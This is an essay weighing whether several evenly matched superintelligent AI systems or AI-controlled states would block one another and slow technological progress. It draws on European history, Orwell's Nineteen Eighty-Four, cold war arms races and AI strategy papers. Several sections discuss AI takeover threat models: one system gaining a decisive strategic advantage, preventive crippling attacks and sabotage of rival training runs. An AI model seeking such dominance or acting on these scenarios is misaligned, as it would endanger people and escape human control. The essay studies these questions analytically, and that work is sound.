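# Whether several competing advanced intelligences would check one another and slow technological progress

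## What the claim is and what would have to be true

Several actors of very great and roughly equal power may one day share the world. They could be superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, or the states and companies that command such systems. One expectation is that large technological changes would stall, because each actor could spoil what the others attempt and would fear what a rival might build next. The opposite expectation is that the actors would race, because any that waited would fall behind. Both ideas are older than AI. David Hume credited the rivalry of neighbouring states with the growth of learning, while George Orwell, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, imagined three superstates so evenly matched that invention had nearly stopped.

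The racing view is much more common in writing about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the mere possibility of one country gaining world dominance through AI could set off an intense arms race between the United States and China that compromises safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly listed arms races in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) among the problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, and added that competitors may overtake a state that stagnates. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his later book, lists slower AI progress as a benefit of collaboration between projects, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that rivalry slows progress.

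*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) is the closest recent statement of the other view. Millidge compares AI powers to players of a strategy game such as *Civilization*. The leading player could beat any one opponent but not several at once, so the weaker players form coalitions and contain the leader. He expects "a somewhat stable AGI oligopoly" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across the board). His argument is about who ends up in charge, and it leaves open whether the members of the oligopoly would invent things slowly or at full speed.

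### Terms

An *advanced actor* is an AI system, or a state or company that controls such systems, powerful enough to affect the course of the world. *Blocking* is one actor preventing another from developing or using something, by force, sabotage, law, threat or denial of inputs such as computer chips. A *stalemate* is a lasting condition in which no actor can make a large change that the others oppose. *Lock-in* is a condition in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values they rule by, stays fixed for a very long time.

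Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would count, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. In a *multipolar world*, several actors hold comparable power and none rules the rest. Such a world could end if one actor gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the leader to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could stop all other AI programmes by force. In that case one actor would block the rest, whereas a stalemate requires all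 of them to block one another.

A *balance of power* is a distribution of strength and possible alliances that keeps any one actor from dominating. The *offence-defence balance* is how much harder or easier it is to attack successfully than to defend. A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects its rival to be stronger later. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone reacts.

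Whether several advanced actors would exist depends partly on timing. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, reduces this to one inequality. The first system ends up alone if A < L + D, where A is the time it needs to prepare a crippling attack, L is how far the second system lags behind, and D is the time the second needs to prepare a defence. With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a single survivor is close to certain. If the lag is cut to 15 and the attack time raised to 30, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The model assumes that the leader strikes as soon as it can, which makes it harder for several powers to survive. It also shows that being "roughly matched" is a demanding condition, because a lag of a few months, though short by historical standards, may still be fatal if an attack takes days.

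### Discovery, use and change in the world

The speed of progress can mean three things: how fast people or machines discover things, how fast someone puts the discoveries to use, and how fast the wider world changes, including who holds power and how most people live. Nuclear fission shows the gaps between them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), notes that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 and that the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Even then, being the only country with the bomb did not give the United States control of the world. Wu argues that rivals can use the interval to prepare countermeasures, which usually takes less time than preparing to dominate.

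AI could widen these gaps between discovery and use. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They also want governments to remove obstacles to applying such AI, which concedes that discovery does not lead automatically to use. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics make a similar point, that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Those obstacles exist even without a rival, and a rival would also want the idea never to be used.

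A stalemate could therefore slow the use of new technology, and the wider changes it brings, without slowing discovery. Opponents can threaten or sabotage the tests that a new weapon needs and the factories that a new industry needs, but a proof or a design can be stored on a server. Research might continue at a fast pace while borders, armies and the economy barely changed, with a growing stock of inventions that nobody dares to deploy. That stock would make the stalemate fragile, since any actor that found a way past its opponents could deploy many of these inventions at once.

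AI research is a partial exception, because its discoveries depend on large data centres. An opponent can slow discovery directly by stopping a training run (the long computation that produces a new model). If AI systems are doing most of the research by then, stopping a run also slows discovery in every other field.

"Slow" also needs a baseline. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about a century of progress in a decade, and mutual blocking halves the pace, the decade would still bring fifty years of progress. That is slower than without blocking, but five times their starting rate. Someone could therefore accept that rivals would check one another and still expect faster technological progress than in any previous decade.

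### Seeing, stopping and preferring to stop

For competing intelligences to slow progress by checking one another, each must be able to see what the others are doing, be able to stop it without losing too much itself, and prefer stopping it to copying it.

AI capabilities are harder to observe than most weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often off target, so two governments could honestly disagree about which is ahead. Wu adds that a leader may not know that some of its competitors exist. Secrecy can also give a project away. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger recall that German scientists stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, which itself hinted at a bomb project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*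 (2025) describes AI chips with built-in controls that could let a state verify that its rivals' systems do not threaten it. The related *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) extends this to "balance of power guarantees", assurances that AI development will not significantly shift the balance among major states.

However, knowing more about rivals' capabilities does not necessarily lead to restraint. Turchin and Denkenberger cite work by Bostrom in which a race slows when no competitor knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. An actor that sees a rival pulling ahead and can do nothing about it has a strong reason to speed up.

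Opinion is split on whether states could stop one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a standoff like the nuclear one, in which any state that tries to gain dominance must expect disabling sabotage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and bombing data centres would mean bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They allow that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, but it would then be acting only when the project was already close to success.

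A stalemate needs actors that are hard to destroy and projects that are easy to sabotage. If the actors themselves are easy to destroy, whoever moves first may eliminate the rest and end the competition. Nobody can block anyone else's progress, however, if the projects are as easy to defend as the actors. The present world looks somewhat like what a stalemate needs, with data centres standing in the open and nuclear submarines hidden at sea. Rendall and colleagues record both the fear that AI would expose the submarines and the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

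The preference for stopping over copying may be the hardest of the three to secure. Copying restores parity and also brings the benefits of the invention. Millidge argues that even an actor certain to lose the race gains by racing, because a shorter gap leaves the winner less time to turn its lead into domination. An actor that wants to preserve a balance therefore has as much reason to catch up with a rival as to block it.

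*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would rather pause than race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. Each state weighs how bad that catastrophe would be against the value of winning safely, given the size of its lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. If both rate the catastrophe as bad enough, both pause. If they rate it as somewhat less bad, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. If they rate it as less bad still, racing is the only stable outcome when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners is most tempting then. Restraint in this model comes from fear of the technology rather than from being evenly matched. The states have no option of sabotaging each other, so the result bears on what they would prefer and provides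 little evidence about whether they would block each other.

Any checking would probably be selective. Competitors have little reason to stop a rival's cancer drug that they can copy next year, but much more reason to stop a technology that gives its first user lasting power over the rest, because a copy would come too late.

### Who needs whose consent

Suppose five actors each have a 50% chance of favouring some step, independently of one another. If any one of them can take the step alone, the probability that it happens is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, because all five would have to oppose it to prevent it. If any one of them can block the step, the probability falls to 0.5^5, or about 3%. The same actors with the same opinions could therefore produce fast or slow progress, depending on whether each needs the others' consent to act.

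| Chance that each of five actors favours the step | Any one can take it | Any one can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Adding actors widens the gap between the two rules. If each of two actors has a 50% chance of approving a step, the step has a 75% chance of happening when either can take it alone and a 25% chance when both must agree. With ten actors, the chances are 99.9% and 0.1%, so we can infer little from the number of great powers without knowing which rule applies. These figures also assume that the actors decide independently. If all five always reach the same verdict, the step has a 50% chance under either rule. A veto may also only delay the step. If the five reconsider once a year and form fresh opinions each time, the 3% chance that they all agree in a given year adds up to about 27% over ten years.

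Any one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is mainly about the single rash actor who goes ahead alone, but it treats such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, with one actor blocking the rest. Most research needs no such agreement, since a laboratory does not ask foreign governments for permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes a proposal to give states a similar veto over large AI training runs, using chips that would not start a run until several states approved it.

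Without such a device, attempts to block a project can fail, and if sabotage is unreliable, the outcome is much closer to the race than to the stalemate. If one actor has decided to go ahead and four others each have a 50% chance of opposing it, the project survives about 6% of the time when every attempt to block it works. It survives 32% of the time if each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and 81% of the time if each has a 10% chance.

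### How much of the claim is in print

Hardly anyone has argued in full both that matched advanced actors would check one another and that technology would slow as a result. We have to piece the case together from history, the theory of international relations, the economics of blocked inventions and the AI literature, where most authors supply only one half. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a blog post on artificial superintelligences, argues for the first half, that several of them would deter any one from trying to dominate, much as nuclear powers deter each other. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a network of AIs that polices its members as an immune system polices cells, so that none can grow without limit, and also mention a "semi-stable" cold war between two AIs. Wu uses the word "stalemate" and expects the effects of rival systems to cancel out, but in Wu's best case technology flourishes.

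Takahashi comes closest to making the whole claim. In his multipolar scenario, the performance of AI systems stagnates before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. But his main example of what could cause this is an international treaty, which is agreed restraint rather than rivals thwarting each other.

The causation could also run the other way. Turchin and Denkenberger expect more AIs to coexist if self-improvement is slow, and Millidge likewise treats slow self-improvement as a reason to expect many powers. If they are right, many matched AIs and modest progress could occur together without any blocking, so finding both would be weak evidence that one had caused the other.

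*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post in favour of many AI powers, instead lists institutional stagnation among the dangers of having only one. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) says that an AI race could end in a standstill if the racers destroy each other's ability to continue.

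## Hume's case that rival states speed up invention, and how it has been tested

The belief that a lone power stagnates while rivals keep one another inventive is at least as old as the Enlightenment. Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, an essay from 1742, claimed that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". He passed quickly over the reason most people would think of first, that neighbours try to outdo each other. (In a later essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, he added that this emulation keeps industry alive in all the rival nations.)

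Hume put more weight on the limits that small territories place on rulers. The ruler of a large country, he argued, can oppress a distant province without other provinces noticing, and unhappy provinces hesitate to rebel because they cannot tell whether the rest would join in. In a small state, everyone hears of an outrage at once. Hume thought people became curious about the world only after law had made them secure, so restrained government had to come first.

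He also thought a famous name could stifle inquiry as badly as a tyrant. Rival nations are protected from this because they dislike deferring to each other's celebrities. The French were devoted to Descartes until foreigners found the weak points in his philosophy, and Newton's harshest examiners were also foreigners. In China, the authority of Confucius spread throughout the empire and nobody dared to dispute it. Hume offered this as one reason the sciences had advanced so slowly there.

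In Hume's account, neighbouring states check one another, and learning advances because of it. But this check applied only to beliefs. A French philosopher could reject Newton's theory of gravity but could not stop Newton from working on it. Hume did not consider rivals who could wreck or forbid each other's research.

### Exile, patronage and war

Hume's essay also lacks what is now the best-known part of the argument, that a thinker in trouble can leave. That point comes from his friend Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome, who wrote that a tyrant's victim in modern Europe could easily find "a secure refuge" abroad, whereas the Roman Empire had "filled the world". The economic historian Joel Mokyr has collected many examples. His *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005) reports that in 1723 the king of Prussia gave the philosopher Christian Wolff 48 hours to leave the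 country or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and the next king invited him back in 1740.

Exile did not always protect dissenters. Miguel Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from the Catholic authorities in France, only for Protestant Geneva to burn him at the stake in 1553. Both sides condemned that heresy, but they agreed on little else, and Mokyr describes the result as "a coordination failure in the suppression of innovation". Pope Paul IV, a hardliner of the 1550s, fell out with the Habsburgs, the strongest Catholic power, and denounced as a heretic the cardinal leading the Catholic reaction in England. Printers in one country produced books that another had banned, and smugglers carried them back in, so a new idea could survive as long as one ruler tolerated it.

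Rulers also competed to hire talent. Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, describes how the kings of France and Poland made lucrative offers to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani in 1666. The Grand Duke of Tuscany then appointed him court mathematician to keep him. Some of this demand was military. Galileo did freelance work for the Venetian arsenal and invented a compass for gunnery. Immanuel Kant argued in 1784 that no state could let its development slow without losing power relative to the rest, and that rulers would have to tolerate more liberty because restricting it would damage their own trade.

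The case is fairly strong for weapons. Mokyr, citing the economic historian Philip Hoffman, credits Europe's lead in military technology to nearly continuous wars among its states, which paid for new arms and gave their makers constant practice. Whether war helped invention in general is much less clear. Mokyr warns that the fighting was sometimes costly enough to wipe out the gains from competition, and that rulers spent most of their taxes on it in the early years. He also doubts that competition reliably made governments treat their inventors well. In his view, what mattered was that no government was strong enough to impose its orthodoxy on the whole continent.

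### What the modern studies explain

To test this argument, researchers have to explain why Europe stayed divided and find out whether the division made it more inventive. Most of the quantitative work is on the first question.

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, attribute the difference to the direction of outside threats. In their model a continent is a line, and each state on it chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to keep. The army weakens with distance from the capital. If a severe threat comes from one end only, a single empire can concentrate its resources there, while a small state at that end may be unable to pay for its own defence. If threats come from both ends and armies weaken quickly with distance, several states withstand them better than one. China faced mainly the nomads of the northern steppe, whereas Europe faced Vikings,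 Magyars, Arabs and others from several sides.

Chinese records fit the model. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was united. Tax levels fit too, since in 1750 European governments collected about 58 grams of silver per head on average, against about 12 in China. In the model, an empire without rivals keeps its subjects quiet partly by taxing them lightly, while competing states need the money for their armies. Hume had similarly suggested in a footnote that China's weak army left the emperor afraid of rebellion and so kept his rule moderate. China was so populous, however, that its total revenue still exceeded that of any European state in the comparison.

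Ko and colleagues do not examine innovation in their study, but they suggest how division might have helped it. When a united China fell, the whole country fell at once. Its population shrank by roughly 30 million, about a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions. Techniques that existed mainly in craftsmen's heads could die with them. On this account, Europe's advantage was that it lost less of what it knew, not that it invented faster.

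Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, ask whether geography alone could have produced Europe's political division. They divide the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's march in radius and each an independent state in 1000 BCE. Over 500 five-year rounds, neighbours fight, winners annex territory and border regions sometimes secede. Fertile land attracts more wars and supports stronger armies, while mountains, seas and extreme climates make conquest harder. Across 30 runs, China tends to end up as one state and Europe does not. Either Europe's mountain barriers or the location of China's best farmland in one large northern plain is enough alone to produce this contrast. The two regions unite at a similar pace only when the simulation removes both the barriers and the differences in fertility.

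The simulation does not include technology, so it cannot show that division caused invention. It does help answer the objection that Europe stayed divided because it was already inventive, since Europe's states remain separate in the simulation without any inventions. But coasts, rivers and soils also affect trade and farming, and they could have made Europe richer in ways unrelated to the number of states.

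The historian Walter Scheidel tries to answer both questions together in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which argues that Europe's later growth happened because no empire replaced Rome's. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues summarise the book as saying that division prevented anyone from shutting innovation down and that military competition led states to develop better institutions. Scheidel works mainly by comparing regions and by asking how much history would have to change for a new empire to form. Such comparisons can show that empire and slow growth went together in China, but they cannot easily separate the effect of empire from everything else that distinguished China from Europe.

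Mokyr's 2005 study comes closest to testing the link itself. He counted how often each of 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750 moved. If rulers gradually learned that suppression was futile, fewer thinkers would have had to flee, and the number of moves should have fallen. The average fell from 4.8 moves for people born between 1500 and 1550 to 3.3 for those born between 1650 and 1700.

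This is weak support. The count includes moves for study or work and moves within a country, and Mokyr admits that nobody could separate the motives without researching each life. The theory is also hard to contradict with such data, because frequent moves can mean that thinkers were escaping and rare moves can mean that rulers had given up suppressing them. Italy fits the theory poorly, since it was divided among many states but its scientists moved only 3.3 times on average, slightly less than British scientists and much less than German ones. The sample also leaves out any thinker whom the authorities silenced completely, because it includes only people successful enough to appear in a modern reference work.

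### When one ruler says stop

The other half of the argument is that a single authority can halt a technology. The geographer Jared Diamond wrote, in a passage that Ko and colleagues quote, that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation". His most famous example is the Ming dynasty's ocean fleet. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven huge expeditions through the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa, and then the court stopped sending them. Columbus, by contrast, took his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down.

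Historians have corrected much of the popular story that China abandoned the sea just as it was about to discover the world. Zheng He followed routes that merchants had used for centuries. Edward Dreyer argues in his 2007 biography of the admiral that the fleets were meant to overawe foreign rulers into paying tribute, not to explore. They were extremely expensive, and the Mongols on the northern frontier were a more urgent problem. The Ming court cancelled its own programme, but Chinese seafaring continued. A ban on private overseas trade predated the voyages, but smugglers evaded it on a large scale and the court relaxed it in 1567. The cancellation still supports part of Hume's case, because a shipbuilder had no second Chinese court to take the project to, although it was also a single court that had been able to pay for such fleets.

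Japan's firearms are the other standard case. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades rival warlords were fielding thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family united the country in the early 1600s, gunmaking declined and the designs hardly changed for two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the case, describing it as a society's choice to return to the sword.

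The Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking and required licences, but it never abolished guns, and lords kept them in their armouries. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has described how common guns were in villages, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. The decline happened mainly because peace left little reason to buy better weapons. Guns improved while the warlords were fighting and stopped improving once one of them had won, so Japan is better evidence that rivalry drives weapons technology than that a ruler can suppress it. The pause was also safe only while Japan was isolated. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few years the Japanese began buying and copying modern weapons.

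### Song China and Europe's long wait

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is evidence against the view that unity is bad for invention. Under its rule the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons, movable type and the magnetic compass for navigation. Ko and colleagues quote the historian Eric Jones's judgement that China came "within a hair's breadth" of industrialising in the fourteenth century. A large united country also has advantages, since it contains more potential inventors and a bigger market for their inventions.

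Defenders of Hume can reply that the Song always had rivals. They shared the region with the Liao and Western Xia states, lost northern China to the Jin in 1127, and developed many of their gunpowder weapons in wars with these states. I find this reply persuasive for weapons, but it does little to explain the printing and commerce that flourished inside one very large state.

Timing is another problem for Hume's case. Europe had 37 states in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300, according to the count Ko and colleagues use, yet the great rise in living standards came only after 1800. Southeast Asia was even more fragmented than Europe and did not industrialise first, so division alone was clearly not enough.

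Mokyr answers that Europe also needed a shared intellectual world. From the Renaissance onwards, scholars across the continent wrote to each other, read each other's books and judged each other's work in what they called the Republic of Letters. A discovery made in one small state could therefore win its author a reputation and a job in any of the others. Voyages and new instruments had also shown that the ancients were often wrong. These developments explain the delay, but they also make division only one of several causes, and Mokyr does not think the outcome was certain even then. His later book *A Culture of Growth*, as quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), says that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

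### Rivals that can reach each other's laboratories

Hume's argument and its successors assume that rulers have little power beyond their own borders. In early modern Europe, each additional state was another place where a banned book might be printed. If every state had been able to destroy the others' printing presses, additional states would have increased the risk of censorship, because any one hostile ruler could have suppressed a book everywhere. European thinkers would then have lost the protection they got from rulers' failure to agree on an orthodoxy, since no agreement would have been needed.

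Early modern Europe is a partial example of this, because the Catholic Church had power across borders. Hume called it "one large state within itself" and blamed it for the schools all teaching a single philosophy. The preacher Bernardino Ochino fled the Roman Inquisition and eventually found shelter in Poland, which expelled him in 1564 under pressure from the papacy. Yet Mokyr describes medieval Europe as remarkably inventive. The Church policed doctrine and mostly left mills and clocks alone, which suggests that rivals with power across borders would slow the technologies they feared and have little effect on the rest.

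Longer military reach would also threaten the division into rival states. In the model of Ko and colleagues, several states withstand threats from two sides better than one empire does only if armies lose strength quickly over distance. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues remove the obstacles of terrain, climate and sea from their model, Europe also falls under one dominant empire, a few centuries after China. If advanced actors could strike anywhere within minutes, something other than geography would have to keep one of them from absorbing the others.

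The military motive carries over much better. A government that fears a rival's AI has the same reason to pay for its own as Venice had to pay Galileo, however far away the rival is. But it could also spend the money on sabotage, an option Venice largely lacked. Whether rivalry speeds up research would then depend partly on whether it is cheaper to build a better system or to cripple the other side's.

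The protection against forgetting that Ko and colleagues describe matters less now, because a design stored on many computers can outlast its makers. Openness is more important. European scholars published because a reputation brought them patrons, and their rivals could then build on their work. Competing AI projects have strong reasons to keep their best results secret. If they do, each will have to rediscover what the others already know, and progress could be slower than among cooperating projects even if no project blocks another.

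## Orwell's forecast of a standstill between superpowers, and the cold war record

By the 1940s, bombers and then atomic weapons let the strongest states reach into each other's territory in a way that rulers could not in Hume's day. Two writers of that decade predicted a deadlock between a few giant states. James Burnham, an American political theorist, made this prediction in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He expected three "super-states" to replace the many sovereign nations, each growing out of a region with advanced industry: the northern United States, north-central Europe, and Japan with eastern China.

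Burnham thought a single world state very unlikely, because no group could administer the whole planet and no army could patrol it. He expected the super-states to go to war, ostensibly to conquer each other, but thought that even two of them together could not win a lasting victory over the third. Their wars would settle only who ruled the rest of the world. He also expected them to develop poorer regions that private investors had given up on as unprofitable, and he did not infer from the military standstill that technology would slow down.

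George Orwell adopted Burnham's picture of a world divided among three powers, though he thought Burnham was a poor forecaster. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Orwell called the theory extremely plausible and then listed its failed predictions. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, to leave the Soviet Union alone until after defeating Britain, and to remain a great power alongside Japan.

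Orwell expected a deadlock because of the price of the atomic bomb. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), he proposed that expensive weapons such as battleships strengthen governments, while cheap ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance. The bomb seemed so expensive that only three or four countries could make it. Those countries would be unable to conquer one another and would probably agree, without saying so, never to use it on each other. Orwell feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", which only slow changes in population could upset. He called it a "cold war" and a "peace that is no peace".

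In that essay, Orwell predicted a stalemate but not an end to invention. *You Do Not Exist* (2024), a study of the novel by the IEA, a London think tank, quotes an earlier letter in which he had hinted at such an end. In a world of superstates "unable to conquer one another", he wrote, two and two could become five if the leader wished it.

### From stalemate to stagnation

Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes such a standstill in a forbidden book that the hero reads. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are permanently at war over a belt of land that holds about a fifth of the world's people, but no two of them combined could conquer the third. They fought an atomic war in the 1950s and stopped after some hundreds of bombs, because a few more would have ended organised society and their own power with it. They have since stockpiled bombs without using them, though they have no treaty.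 Farmers plough with horses, soldiers still carry rifles, and warfare has hardly changed for thirty or forty years.

Orwell attributes this standstill mostly to causes other than rivalry. Wars and revolutions have made the world poor, and free inquiry cannot survive in a society so strictly controlled. The rulers also fear abundance, since people with leisure and education would soon notice that they did not need rulers, so they use up the surplus on weapons. Rivalry matters because the danger of losing a war used to force governments to let their gun designers believe that two and two make four. Without that danger, a government can believe whatever it likes, and in Orwell's world none of the superpowers can be conquered.

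This explains why rulers might neglect science, but not why none of them takes it up again in secret. Orwell says they must stay at "the same low level of military technique as their rivals". But states could match one another just as easily at a high level, and the low level lasts only while all of them stay there. If one state did serious research for ten years, it might find the "unanswerable weapon" that all three are looking for, and the other two would have to respond. Orwell avoids this problem by making the research hopeless, with laboratories that never close but never produce anything important.

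In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the standstill depends on an unspoken agreement among three ruling groups not to seriously pursue an advantage. Nobody sabotages a rival's laboratory. This agreement suits the groups because each has more to fear from its own subjects than from its neighbours.

Such an agreement can depend on trust, as a pause does in the AI race that Roussel and colleagues modelled. If the danger that progress brings a ruler at home outweighs the gain from getting ahead of rivals, but not the loss from falling behind them, the ruler will hold off for as long as the rivals do and resume once one of them does. In the novel, the gain and the loss are both close to zero, because no weapon ever changes anything. After 1945, the American and Soviet governments had good reason to think the loss from falling behind was enormous.

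The economist Bryan Caplan discussed the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* with readers on Econlib in 2021. One reader objected that an arms race was inevitable and would eventually lead to all-out war, when one bloc got ahead or the others feared that it had. Caplan replied that nuclear weapons made the stalemate plausible. Both were partly right about the cold war, which had an arms race but no all-out war.

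### A stalemate with busy laboratories

Orwell's forecast about the fighting was good. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, the borders of Europe hardly moved between the late 1940s and 1989, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Orwell's forecast about science was badly wrong. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2018 that American military research alone made up 36% of the world's research and development in 1960. The Pentagon's research budget rose from about $14 billion in 1980 to about $36 billion in 1987, nearly doubling after inflation.

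Soviet figures are much less reliable, because for decades the government published a single, implausibly small number for defence. Its first detailed military budget, for 1989, came to 77.3 billion roubles. Research and development took 15.3 billion of that, about a fifth, compared with about an eighth of the Pentagon's budget that year. Western analysts thought the true total was higher, and commonly estimated that half or more of all Soviet research was military.

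Weapons changed quickly during the cold war. The hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, American submarines began carrying nuclear missiles on patrol in 1960, and by 1970 a single American missile could send three warheads to separate targets. Some government spending on the rivalry also changed civilian life. In 1962 the American government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the country, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, and the internet grew out of a Pentagon network.

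The stalemate caused much of this activity. It held only while each side could strike back after a surprise attack, and new weapons kept putting that ability in doubt. Bombers on airfields were easy targets for missiles, so both sides put missiles in hardened silos. As missiles became more accurate, the silos became vulnerable, which made submarines more valuable, and both navies looked for better ways to find them. The real superpowers depended on machines that became obsolete, unlike the oceans, open land and huge populations that protect Orwell's superstates.

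Each side's ignorance of the other's weapons added to the pressure. A new missile could take most of a decade to develop, so planners had to prepare for whatever the other side might have by then. In the late 1950s many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the government sped up its own programmes. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles.

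Research was also one of the safer ways left for the superpowers to compete. Invading West Germany might have started a nuclear war, but designing a better missile would not, at least in the short run. The nuclear stalemate therefore seems to have shifted their rivalry toward research, which is nearly the reverse of what happens in Orwell's novel.

Neither superpower made much effort to stop the other's research by force. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet bomb programme in the late 1940s and the Chinese one in 1963 and 1964, but attacked neither. The main attempt to block progress came from the United States and its allies, which used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports of computers, machine tools and other technology to communist countries until 1994. These restrictions probably held back Soviet computing, though Soviet agents smuggled or stole much of the restricted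 technology.

Soviet science gives some support to Orwell's reasoning. In 1948 Stalin's government suppressed modern genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, and Soviet biology took decades to recover. Officials also planned a conference for 1949 to attack relativity and quantum mechanics, but cancelled it. According to one account reported by the historian David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the atomic project's scientific head had warned that there would be no bomb without those theories. Fear of a rival protected physics, as Orwell would have expected. But that fear never went away, so military research never became the daydreaming he described.

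The balance ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons still in working order. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that Orwell did not consider in 1945 what would happen if one of the super-states collapsed. He came closer in his 1946 essay on Burnham. A commenter on Econlib quotes its prediction that the Russian regime will "either democratize itself, or it will perish".

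### Technologies that rivals held back

The arms race had exceptions, and cold war governments had a precedent for them in earlier limits on battleships. According to EBSCO's summary, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The student historians of StMU Research Scholars add that the treaty banned new capital ships for ten years and limited later ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. A 1930 treaty extended the pause and limited smaller warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, with 18-inch guns and a displacement far above the old maximum.

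The treaty held for nearly fifteen years, but naval competition did not stop. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction because the rivals built heavy cruisers and submarines instead of battleships. In an interview about his book *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), the historian John Kuehn argues that the treaty spurred the American navy to innovate. He points especially to a clause against new fortifications in the Pacific, which forced the navy to plan a fleet that could fight far from any land base. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book, finds it convincing that the treaty left the American navy stronger by 1941, even though it froze battleship construction.

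In 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, sceptics cited the naval treaties as proof that such schemes needed strict enforcement. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, wanted a United Nations authority to own or manage every dangerous activity from uranium mining onwards, with no veto to protect violators from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet government insisted that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

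In 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Baruch's plan would have stopped Soviet scientists from learning what American scientists already knew, and the Soviet government had little reason to accept that. The major nuclear limits all came later, when the Soviet Union had its own arsenal to bargain with.

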